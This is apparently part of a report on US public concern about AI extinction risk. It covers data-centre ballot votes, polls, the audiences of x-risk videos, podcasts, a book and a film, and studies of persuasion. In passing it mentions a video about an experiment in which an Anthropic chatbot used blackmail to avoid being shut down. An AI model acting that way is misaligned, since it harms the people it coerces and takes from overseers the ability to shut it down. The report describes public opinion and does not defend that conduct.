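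Most senior congressional staff had not expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April, staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) predicted which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff differed little on AI, at 7% and 5%.

### The votes against data centres

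People voted against AI's infrastructure even though AI ranked low among public priorities. On 3 November, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) takes that count from CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

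National polls had shown a similar pattern. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. The most common answer was "very bad", at 32%. Opposition was stronger when the data centre would be nearby. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21% supported one.

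Voters also judged politicians on the issue. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them for it. Dislike was more common among Democratic voters (75%) than Republican voters (44%), but only 14% of Republican voters liked such officials.

Concern about AI therefore does sometimes lead to action. But opponents of data centres cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, and nothing in the election results shows that voters were trying to prevent human extinction. Polling from before the election is consistent with the motives opponents cited. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned over the previous year about AI's effects on the environment.

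Some voters may have used the ballot to object to AI in general. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found in July that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 14% were more excited. A voter who is concerned about AI but doesn't feel strongly about water use might still welcome a chance to vote against the industry. Vote counts don't distinguish these voters from those worried about their bills. Message tests, which compare reactions to different arguments, are better suited to doing so.

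A ballot measure resembles a prompted poll question because it presents a single issue to people who have mostly come to vote on other things. A voter who ranks data centres tenth among their concerns can still vote against one with almost no extra effort. Far fewer people did the harder work of drafting the measures, collecting signatures or going to council meetings. The votes are therefore better evidence of what people will do when asked to decide on an issue than of what they will seek out on their own.

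"AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes. Neighbours of a proposed data centre can influence the planning decision, while people worried about extinction have no similar local decision to influence. Part of the difference in political action may therefore come from having fewer opportunities to act, and not just from weaker concern.

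### Shallow concern and latent concern

These results may mean that concern about extinction is shallow. People may agree that AI could end humanity because a pollster has just raised the possibility, then forget about it when the interview ends. Rethink Priorities said in 2023 that more work was needed to tell meaningful attitudes from "pseudo-opinions". People's probability estimates also swing widely when the answer format changes, which suggests that many of them have no settled view.

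On the other reading, the concern is latent, meaning that people hold it sincerely but it has little influence on their priorities until something makes the danger feel real. Jain defended this view by comparing AI with abortion. Most Americans had opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls gave little sign of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Yank-Jacobs expected that AI might become a priority in the same way, and feared that it would take "a crisis".

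The Argument's poll contains one piece of weak evidence that people become more willing to act as harm gets closer. Voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries, but they did not oppose one for software engineering or manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. The evidence is weak because voters may have had other reasons to treat those industries differently.

People's fears about AI may be shallow opinions, or they may be sincere but put aside. In either case people would rank AI low before any disaster, so we can't tell from the low rankings of 2026 which reading is right. Either reading would also explain why people who expect extinction are about as likely as others to rank AI highly.

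Asking the same people again months later would give more useful evidence, since sincere beliefs should be more stable than guesses. Asking whether people would accept a trade-off also helps, but most of the 86% who told Quinnipiac that they wanted safety standards even if they slowed development probably expected companies to bear the burden. A question about paying higher taxes or giving up a useful product would be a harder test.

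The September warnings, a resignation and an essay, partly tested whether news can raise AI's priority. AI remained well below the main election issues in October, which is some evidence against the view that public concern is latent and needs only a triggering event to become a priority. Supporters of that view can reply that these were only warnings, while the end of *Roe* changed people's lives.

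There is good evidence that an event can change priorities quickly. In June 2022, shortly after the mass shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Gallup found that 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy at the top of the list. Four months later the figure had fallen to 38%, and gun policy was in the middle of the list. No other issue's importance changed by more than chance could explain. Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, which may have made the issue seem less urgent to some voters.

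Uvalde and the end of *Roe* are limited as comparisons for extinction because people were reacting to harm that had already happened. Extinction would leave no public to react, so only a smaller accident or a near miss could have the same effect. But voters might respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by demanding better cybersecurity, without becoming any more worried about losing control of AI.

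Jain said that anyone who claimed to know how the politics of AI would develop was "lying, honestly". The data-centre votes make the latent reading plausible for harms that people can see near their homes, but there is much less evidence for it in the case of extinction. If an accident made extinction a priority, gun policy's decline as a priority in 2022 suggests that much of the extra attention could be gone within a few months.

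## Counting the audience for x-risk media

The most popular videos about existential risk from AI have around ten million views each, but shows that cover the subject regularly have much smaller audiences. Over more than a decade, the viewing that can be counted or estimated at the main outlets comes to less than five minutes for each American adult who is very concerned about human survival.

Outlets publish different kinds of figures, and a bigger number doesn't always mean more attention. A one-minute clip with ten million views can take up less of people's time in total than a book with fifty thousand readers.

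### What each number counts

A YouTube view roughly means that someone started watching a video. It doesn't show how long they watched, and one person can account for several views. Advertising can also add views from people who weren't looking for the video.

Subscriber counts can be far above or far below the number of people watching. In Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Robert Miles, who has explained AI risk on YouTube for more than a decade, recalled that his channel had about 1,000 subscribers before it had 1,000 views. Fans of Computerphile, a computing channel on which he often appeared, had subscribed without watching any of its videos. By contrast, Chana Messinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the first long video from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had 8.9 million views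 and brought in about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views.

Podcasters usually report downloads, but many apps download new episodes automatically, so a download may never be played. Book sales can also overstate readership because some buyers never open the book, though others lend it to friends. A cinema ticket is better evidence of attention, since most people who pay for a film stay to the end.

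Watch time is the most useful figure for comparing videos of different lengths:

watch time = views × length × average share watched

AI in Context's first video had about 1.4 million hours of watch time across 8.9 million views by December 2025. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes, or 29% of the roughly half-hour video.

Hours from different channels can be added together, but audiences can't, because the same people may watch several channels.

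### Abramovitch and Chen's study of YouTube channels

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (September 2025), is the most detailed public comparison of these channels. It examines how much viewing each dollar spent on AI safety videos produced. Both authors were connected with Manifund, a funding platform that had supported several such projects.

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on each channel. YouTube doesn't publish how much of each video viewers watch, so Abramovitch assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators. An earlier guess was 50%, until Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, said 30% to 35% was more realistic. Where creators sent their own watch-time data, Abramovitch used that instead.

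The costs included people's time, equipment and editing. Species cost $200,000, half of it for about a year of Spartz's work. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, reported costs of $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. Abramovitch and Chen subtracted income from advertising and sponsorship, because that income meant a channel could partly fund itself.

They then multiplied the minutes watched by three weights to get "quality-adjusted viewer minutes":

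adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- **Qa** is the importance of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and Miles's viewers counted as 12.
- **Qf** is how well the video conveys an important message, with an average Miles video set at 1.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

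If a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, they spend 400,000 minutes watching. Multiplying by weights of 6, 0.5 and 1 gives 1.2 million adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, it produced 240 adjusted minutes per dollar but only 80 actual minutes.

By this measure, good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8 minutes, before any adjustment. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8 minutes, or 24 after tripling the figure because the audience is mostly American.

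The videos look like much better value than advertising, but part of the advantage comes from the weights. Miles's weight of 12 is based largely on an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. Most were at a venue or a social event in San Francisco, and Abramovitch accepted that this biased the answers. A reader of Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a newsletter version of the study, argued that the reference point should be Anthropic's own videos, not a channel as good as Miles's.

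The weights may suit a donor trying to recruit AI researchers, but they are of little use for measuring how many people want to watch, because that measure should count a minute of a student's time the same as a minute of a retired teacher's.

### Michaël Trazzi's corrections

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips about AI risk and whose channels the study had ranked low, disputed much of the data.

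One objection was that 33% is too high for podcasts. On average, people had watched about 12% of Trazzi's most popular podcast episodes, compared with about 40% of a successful 12-minute video. An estimate that assumes 33% for podcasts will therefore be nearly three times too high. A lower share can still mean more time, since 12% of a two-hour episode is 14 minutes and 40% of a 12-minute video is less than five.

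Trazzi also found that the study had counted all 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel as views of its podcast. About 12 million of those views came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast episodes had about one million.

The effect of these corrections is easiest to see with a fixed length. If the podcast's episodes last an hour on average, the two shares give:

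- 1 million views × 1 hour × 33% = 330,000 hours
- 1 million views × 1 hour × 12% = 120,000 hours

Using 17 million views and 33% would give 5.6 million hours if every video were an hour long, 47 times the lower figure. The study's actual error must have been smaller, because the program used each video's own length and the three most popular videos weren't hour-long podcasts. If the other 16 million views were all of ten-minute videos, the original method would have given about 1.2 million hours, which is still ten times too many.

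Trazzi's remaining objection was that some podcasts pay YouTube to promote their episodes, which can show up as a low ratio of likes to views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has one like for every 400 views, a rate that Trazzi put at 20 to 40 times below normal. AI in Context's two videos had at least one like for every 25 views. If a podcast buys nearly all its views and the study assumes that each viewer watched a third of the episode, the result mostly reflects the price of advertising.

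Abramovitch replied that the costs already included advertising, and that paying to reach new viewers is a sensible strategy. That is a fair answer for a study of cost-effectiveness, but bought views are a serious problem for estimating demand, because they reflect what a channel spent rather than how many people wanted to watch.

Abramovitch confirmed that the program had counted the Future of Life Institute's whole channel, said the estimate had a wide margin of error, and promised to update it when the institute sent its own data. Abramovitch had considered assuming that viewers watch a different share of a video depending on its length, but dropped the idea once creators began sending real figures. Chen added that the two of them preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public, because together they had only about a quarter of a full-time job's hours for the project.

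They also disagreed about Trazzi's TikTok clips. Abramovitch had asked for minutes watched but received a number of views, and estimated the minutes. Trazzi then added up the actual minutes by hand and got 4.15 million over about three months, roughly ten times the estimate. Even after Trazzi accepted a higher cost of $26,000, which included unpaid work, this came to 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18.

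Miles's data suggest that the 33% assumption could also be too low. The study estimated 31.6 million minutes of watch time for his channel, but YouTube's records showed 773,130 hours, or 46.4 million minutes. If the program had the views and lengths right, people watched nearly half of each video on average. The program therefore likely underestimated watch time for short explainers and overestimated it for long podcasts, so a creator's own watch-time figure is safer to use when available.

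The choice of measure also changes the ranking. When one commenter recalculated the study's results as views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while AI in Context and Species had about 35 each, Rational Animations had 5 and Doom Debates had 1. The commenter thought a viewer's first minute probably matters much more than their hundredth. Abramovitch disagreed, and would have chosen five or six million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes.

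Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, objected that the method penalises young shows, which spend money before they have built an audience. Later figures partly support this. Doom Debates now gets 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month on $150,000 a year, or about 96 minutes per dollar, though that leaves out Shapira's unpaid time, which the study would have counted as a cost.

### Podcasts and regular shows

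Doom Debates had more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and more than 10,000 podcast downloads a month as of 3 September 2026. According to earlier updates, its views per episode rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 over six months, and it later had 40,000 views a month, about a year before the latest figures.

Shapira estimates that people spend about 25 times as much time on the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show that often covers AI, as on Doom Debates. If the ratio is the same on YouTube, that would be roughly 500,000 hours a month there. Chen wanted to include the podcast in the study because of its influential listeners, but Abramovitch left it out because few of its episodes are about AI safety. It also isn't x-risk media as defined here, although a single episode on extinction may reach more people than a month of Doom Debates.

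YouTube figures miss some podcast listeners. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch that the audio version seemed to get more engagement than the videos.

### Explainer channels

Explainer channels have reached many more people than Doom Debates, mostly through a few very successful videos.

AI in Context's first two long videos had 11.6 million views and 1.8 million hours of watch time between them by December 2025. The first, about "AI 2027", a written scenario in which AI quickly overtakes humans, had 8.9 million views, and the team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000. An 80,000 Hours newsletter sent to 500,000 people helped, but it can account for only a small part of those views. The second, about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. Messinger noted that viewing of both had fallen off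 considerably by then, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people watch the channel in an ordinary month.

The channel Species had more than 300,000 subscribers in spring 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. After Spartz changed its title, one of the channel's videos, about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down, reached 10 million views, roughly 30 times the channel's number of subscribers.

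Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in Abramovitch and Chen's study. It got five views per dollar on a budget of about $4 million, which works out to around 20 million views by September 2025.

Miles's YouTube channel has at least 100,000 subscribers. People have spent 773,130 hours watching it, but this is less than half of the time they have spent watching Miles. Using the study's program, Miles estimated another 97.3 million minutes of viewing, or about 1.6 million hours, for appearances on Computerphile.

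Several of these projects also reach viewers through other people's channels. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. Counting only dedicated x-risk channels misses much of what people see about the subject, but it better indicates how many people seek it out.

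### The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The book reached number 7 on *The New York Times* bestseller list for print and e-book nonfiction, and number 8 on its hardcover nonfiction list.

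That list ranks books but doesn't give sales figures. For a rough comparison, the 15th-place book on a Publishers Weekly (2026) bestseller list sold 4,262 copies in one week in January. The two lists work differently and sales vary by season, but a book in the top ten has probably sold at least several thousand copies in its best week.

Some early buyers already agreed with the book. MIRI (2026) thanked its supporters for their help with the launch and said the book might not have become a bestseller without them. A first-week ranking can therefore reflect how well a campaign organised its supporters as much as how curious the public was.

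By June 2026 the book was also available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). MIRI (2025) says millions of people have watched interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares or their other appearances. If that is right, far more people have heard them speak than have read the book, though probably for much less time each. Ten thousand readers who each took six hours to read the book would have spent 60,000 hours on it, as much as three months of YouTube viewing for Doom Debates.

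### *The AI Doc* and other films

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by spring, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, but the cinema audience was a small fraction of that.

The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), a page on a box-office tracking site, lists ticket sales of $646,020 for the film's opening weekend and $1,271,825 for the two weeks to 9 April. Sales fell by 61% in the second weekend. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw the film in American cinemas, or one for every 55 views of the trailer. At that price, the three-day opening weekend would have drawn fewer than 70 people per cinema.

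This was a modest result for a film in nearly 800 cinemas, but most documentaries do worse. Kramer and Kramer, the makers of *Holding Liat*, wrote that their film was the second-highest-earning documentary in the country when it had taken $33,000 in four weeks. *Melania*, in first place, took about $7 million in its opening weekend, which Fortune (2026) called the best start for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films. *The AI Doc* took less than a tenth of that, but if its box office showed that people don't care about AI, the same would be true of the subject of almost every other documentary.

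The box-office total also leaves out everyone who watched at home after the video release on 14 April. In cinemas, 106,000 people watching a 104-minute film adds up to about 184,000 hours. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence that is free on YouTube, had 507,000 views by September 2025. If the average view lasted a third of the film, that adds up to about 76,000 hours. Trazzi thought the film had cost less than $20,000 to make.

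### The "AI 2027" scenario

"AI 2027" began as a long document on a website, but the best audience figures for it come from videos. Besides AI in Context's 8.9 million views, Messinger mentions a BBC World Service video about the scenario that did unusually well for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna that did about eight times as well as the channel's average.

Three channels with different presenters and styles did unusually well with the same story, which suggests the story itself attracted viewers. The video figures don't show how many people read the original, and someone who watched nine minutes of a half-hour adaptation may not have reached the part where AI kills everyone.

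### Hours of viewing per concerned American

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 38% of American adults were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That is about 100 million people. If Doom Debates' 20,000 hours of monthly viewing were shared equally among them, each would get:

20,000 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.72 seconds

The result is under one second a month. It leaves out the podcast downloads, but even if people listened to each of the 10,000 for two hours, the total would only double, to 1.4 seconds. The result also includes viewers outside the United States, which makes it too high. Doom Debates doesn't publish where its viewers live, but only a third of Trazzi's TikTok audience was American. If the same share of Doom Debates viewers were American, the YouTube viewing would come to about a quarter of a second a month for each very concerned American.

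The table also includes the larger x-risk channels. Some of the viewing hours are estimates. The estimate for Species assumes that views of its most popular video lasted as long, on average, as views of AI in Context's first video. The estimate for Rational Animations assumes 20 million views of five minutes each.

| Outlet | Period | Hours watched | Seconds per very concerned American |
|---|---|---|---|
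| Doom Debates on YouTube | One year at the September 2026 rate | 240,000 | 9 |
| *The AI Doc* in American cinemas | March to April 2026 | About 184,000 | 7 |
| Robert Miles's own channel | To 2025 | 773,000 | 28 |
| Robert Miles on Computerphile | To 2025 | About 1.6 million | 58 |
| AI in Context's first two long videos | To December 2025 | 1.8 million | 65 |
| Species's most popular video | To spring 2026 | About 1.6 million | 56 |
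| Rational Animations | To September 2025 | About 1.7 million | 60 |
| Total | | About 7.9 million | 283 |

The total is less than five minutes per person, from videos released over more than ten years. It leaves out the other Species videos, most podcasts, books and several smaller channels, but doubling it to allow for them would still give less than ten minutes.

Most very concerned Americans have probably watched none of these videos, and a small number have watched many, so this average doesn't describe a typical person in the group. The 7.9 million hours could come from about 395,000 viewers worldwide watching 20 hours each, which is equal to 0.4% of the number of very concerned Americans, or from 47 million watching ten minutes each. The number of regular viewers matters so much because the same total could come from a small devoted audience or a large casual one.

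The calculation also does not measure the time people spend on AI risk elsewhere. Someone who follows the subject through television news or newspapers may be well informed without ever opening one of these channels.

### Audiences after September 2026

One of the September warnings drew a very large audience. Researcher Jacob Coxon's post on X on 8 September, announcing a resignation from Anthropic, had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026). Fortune (2026) compared it with two similar announcements. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million views in its first 48 hours, and Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million.

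Coxon's post, published seven months after Sharma's, got about 150 times as many views over roughly the same length of time. The difference is far too large to be chance, but X could have changed how widely it shows such posts, and shares by well-known people can multiply a post's reach.

A view on X requires much less of people than a view on YouTube. It means the post appeared on someone's screen as they scrolled, and one person may account for several views. At five seconds per view, 150 million views would total about 208,000 hours. That is more time than people spent watching *The AI Doc* in American cinemas, but less than a sixth of the watch time of AI in Context's first video.

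It is much less clear whether any of those people went on to watch a channel or buy a book, because the published figures for most outlets are too old to show whether audiences grew after September. Doom Debates' numbers stop five days before Coxon's post. The figures for Species date from the spring, and those for AI in Context from the previous December.

Book sales would be hard to interpret even with up-to-date numbers. The bookseller The Nile lists a paperback edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for release on 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's post, and a new, cheaper edition usually raises sales by itself. MIRI (2026) also gave away 1,000 electronic copies in the autumn, which shows its own eagerness to find readers more than public demand for the book.

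Searches might be a better early sign, since people search when they want to know more. Google Trends shows how popular a search term is relative to its peak, so it could show a jump in September and how quickly it faded. It doesn't give the number of people searching, and many of them may have wanted news about Coxon rather than a programme about extinction.

The clearest test would compare a show's watch time in August with its monthly watch time in October and November, and check whether similar shows on other subjects grew over the same period. Doom Debates suits this test because it publishes regularly and has a recent baseline. Before the warnings, Shapira already expected mainstream interest to rise quickly and thought the show could grow by a factor of 10 to 100 within one to three years. Growth by a factor of 100 would bring it to two million hours a month, which is about four times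 the estimate for the Dwarkesh Podcast and would average 72 seconds a month for each of 100 million very concerned Americans.

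## Finding out who watches and what they do next

The people who run x-risk channels know how often viewers start a video but have little evidence of what those viewers do afterwards. Existing studies suggest that audiences are often worried already, and that one article or talk changes their views only modestly.

### From a first view to an action

Several stages separate seeing one video from doing something about AI, and outsiders can see the figures for only a few of them.

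| Stage | What would show it | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a video | Views | Anyone |
| Staying with it | Watch time and the share watched | The channel's owner |
| Coming back | Regular viewers | The channel's owner |
| Subscribing | Subscriber count | Anyone |
| Paying | Donations and memberships | The channel's owner |
| Changing one's mind | The same questions before and after, with a comparison group | Researchers who run such a study |
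| Acting | Emails to politicians, job applications, protests | Whoever receives them, usually without knowing which video prompted them |

People don't always follow this order. Someone can subscribe years after making up their mind, or change their mind after one video and never return.

In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) told a group of AI safety video makers that half or more of a video's viewers leave in the first minute. Shapira and the show's producer therefore spend a couple of hours on that minute alone.

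Channels rarely publish how many viewers come back, but the figures for AI in Context give a rough idea. Even if all 197,000 subscribers gained from its first long video had watched the second one once, they would account for only about 7% of the second video's views. In *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, Messinger adds that after the second video came out, the first still got more views on most days. Most viewers seem to have come for a particular story, probably because YouTube recommended it, rather than because they followed the channel.

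The last two stages are the hardest to observe. Messinger wrote that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but wasn't sure what. The problem also exists outside AI. A commenter who works on animal welfare replied that there are many documentaries about animals but no clear evidence that these films are a cost-effective way to help animals.

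### An audience that arrives worried

Doom Debates' audience was 96% male in February 2026, according to Shapira. Worry about AI isn't concentrated among men, so women, roughly half of the people who might be interested in the subject, are almost absent from the show's audience.

Shapira also said 80% of the audience was in the United States, Britain or Canada, so the American share is probably well above the one-third Trazzi found on TikTok.

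A survey at Harvard University gives more detail about the people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

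For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares invited the audience to answer the same anonymous questions before and after the event. Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered before, 113 answered after, and 89 answered both times.

Before Soares spoke, those 89 people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. In 2023, American adults had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 26% on average. The Harvard question was more likely to draw higher answers, partly because respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

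Answers to the Center for AI Safety's statement make a better comparison, because the surveys used identical wording. Before the event, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the gap reflects who came to the talk more than opinion at the university.

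People who knew little about the subject arrived with estimates similar to everyone else's, so having read a lot about it doesn't seem to explain the high estimates. These people had apparently chosen the event because they were already worried, or at least open to the idea. Only 16 people had heard little or nothing about the subject before, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

Because people choose what to watch, an audience's opinions are poor evidence of what a show has achieved. If a channel surveyed its subscribers and found that nine in ten feared extinction, the result could be due entirely to who subscribes. It would be an equally poor guide to how many other people might be interested.

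After the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose about three times as much, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if rises and falls had been equally likely, a split at least this favourable to rises would occur about once in 17,000 tries.

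Newcomers moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result in the expert row comes from two people who changed their answers. The rest of the table suggests that it is difficult to persuade the public through such events. Nearly half of the 89 people had already heard a great deal or called themselves experts, so those most likely to change their minds were a small part of the audience.

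The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors. Some people may have raised their estimates because that seemed to be the expected answer after an hour in the room. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the average change among the 89 who answered both surveys is too high for the audience as a whole.

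### Experiments on changing people's minds

A comparison group solves part of this problem. Researchers can randomly choose who sees the warnings, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the two groups' answers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, three studies with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

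The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and everyone else staying the same. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. This rise was proportionally smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

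"Capability" was also a loose measure. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and later recognised that people might have confused how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be.

The studies were designed mainly to test the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger third study they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

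Short arguments have had small effects too. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, before and after reading one argument. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Among 500 people, that is about 100 increases and 75 decreases, a difference that chance could just about explain. The average rise for the real arguments was 1.3 percentage points.

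AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Asking viewers whether they found a video convincing may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it convinced them.

In an early round of the poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. A debate show might avoid this effect, since estimates rose at Harvard despite Kestin's counterarguments, possibly because Soares was there to answer them. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would test that explanation.

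Short warnings have not clearly made experts more concerned about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Agreement with statements about the danger shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

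The strongest reaction came from the 97 people to whom Hou and colleagues gave several articles warning of catastrophe. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly worse, and they lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers with its earlier answers, not with those of people who had read neutral texts.

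Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a much bigger effect. After reading an explainer that takes about three minutes, 52% of people (13 of about 25) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Across all four texts in the study, 79% of 100 readers reported at least some increase in concern.

These figures come from a weaker design. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before they read, and had no control group. Readers said how the text had affected them, and many people asked that question will guess which answer the author hopes for. AI Impacts instead measured people's estimates twice, and only a fifth of the estimates went up. The texts and questions differed, but the gap between 79% and 20% is a good reason to distrust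 people's own reports of how much they have changed.

Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading changed people's views. That number measures how much the four texts differed from each other. It would be zero if all four had alarmed everyone equally, or if none had alarmed anyone. Comparing texts can help people choose between them, which is the aim of message tests such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), but it can't show how much any of them changed readers' views.

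Older studies by the Existential Risk Observatory have a similar gap. *Paper summary* describes one in which everyone answered questions before and after seeing the same material, with no comparison group. In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, participants rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing news items and videos.

None of these researchers reported following up with the same people weeks later. If the effect fades within days, a regular show would have to renew it with every episode. Several of the experiments also paid people to read, but viewers at home can leave after a minute, and those who stay probably already find the subject interesting.

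### The people who pay

Money is better evidence of commitment than a view, because giving it costs the viewer something. By September 2026, 70 viewers had given Doom Debates more than $200,000 in total. According to Shapira, the gifts were as follows:

| Size of gift | Donors |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1 |
| $20,000 | 1 |
| $15,000 | 1 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 18 |
| $10 to $500 | 49 |

One person therefore gave up to three-quarters of the money. The 49 smallest donors gave at most $24,500 in total. If the total raised was only slightly above $200,000, everyone outside the top three gave about $20,000 combined, enough for less than two months of production at the show's current budget of $150,000 a year.

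The total mostly reflects the wealth of a few supporters. Shapira told the video makers in February that the show depended on viewers who cared a lot about the cause and had money to spare, including people who bought cryptocurrency early. One viewer had given a bitcoin, which Shapira used to hire a full-time producer and build a studio.

The number of donors is a better sign of how widely viewers share that commitment. It had grown from 25 in February, about six months after the show began asking for money, to 70. That is still a small number, but the show's strategy has probably kept it down. Shapira tells viewers that $1,000 is the smallest donation that meaningfully helps, which may put off people who would have given $10.

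The show would need a much larger audience to rely on ordinary subscriptions. To cover $150,000 a year, it would need 1,250 people paying $10 a month, before fees. If 1% of the audience paid, the rate Shapira used as an illustration, the show would need an audience of 125,000. Advertising brought in about $400 a month in early 2026, and Shapira estimated that it could pay for production only if the show had 25 times as many views.

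Large gifts let a show continue long before its audience could support it, so the show's survival is weak evidence of public demand.

### How people come to work on AI safety

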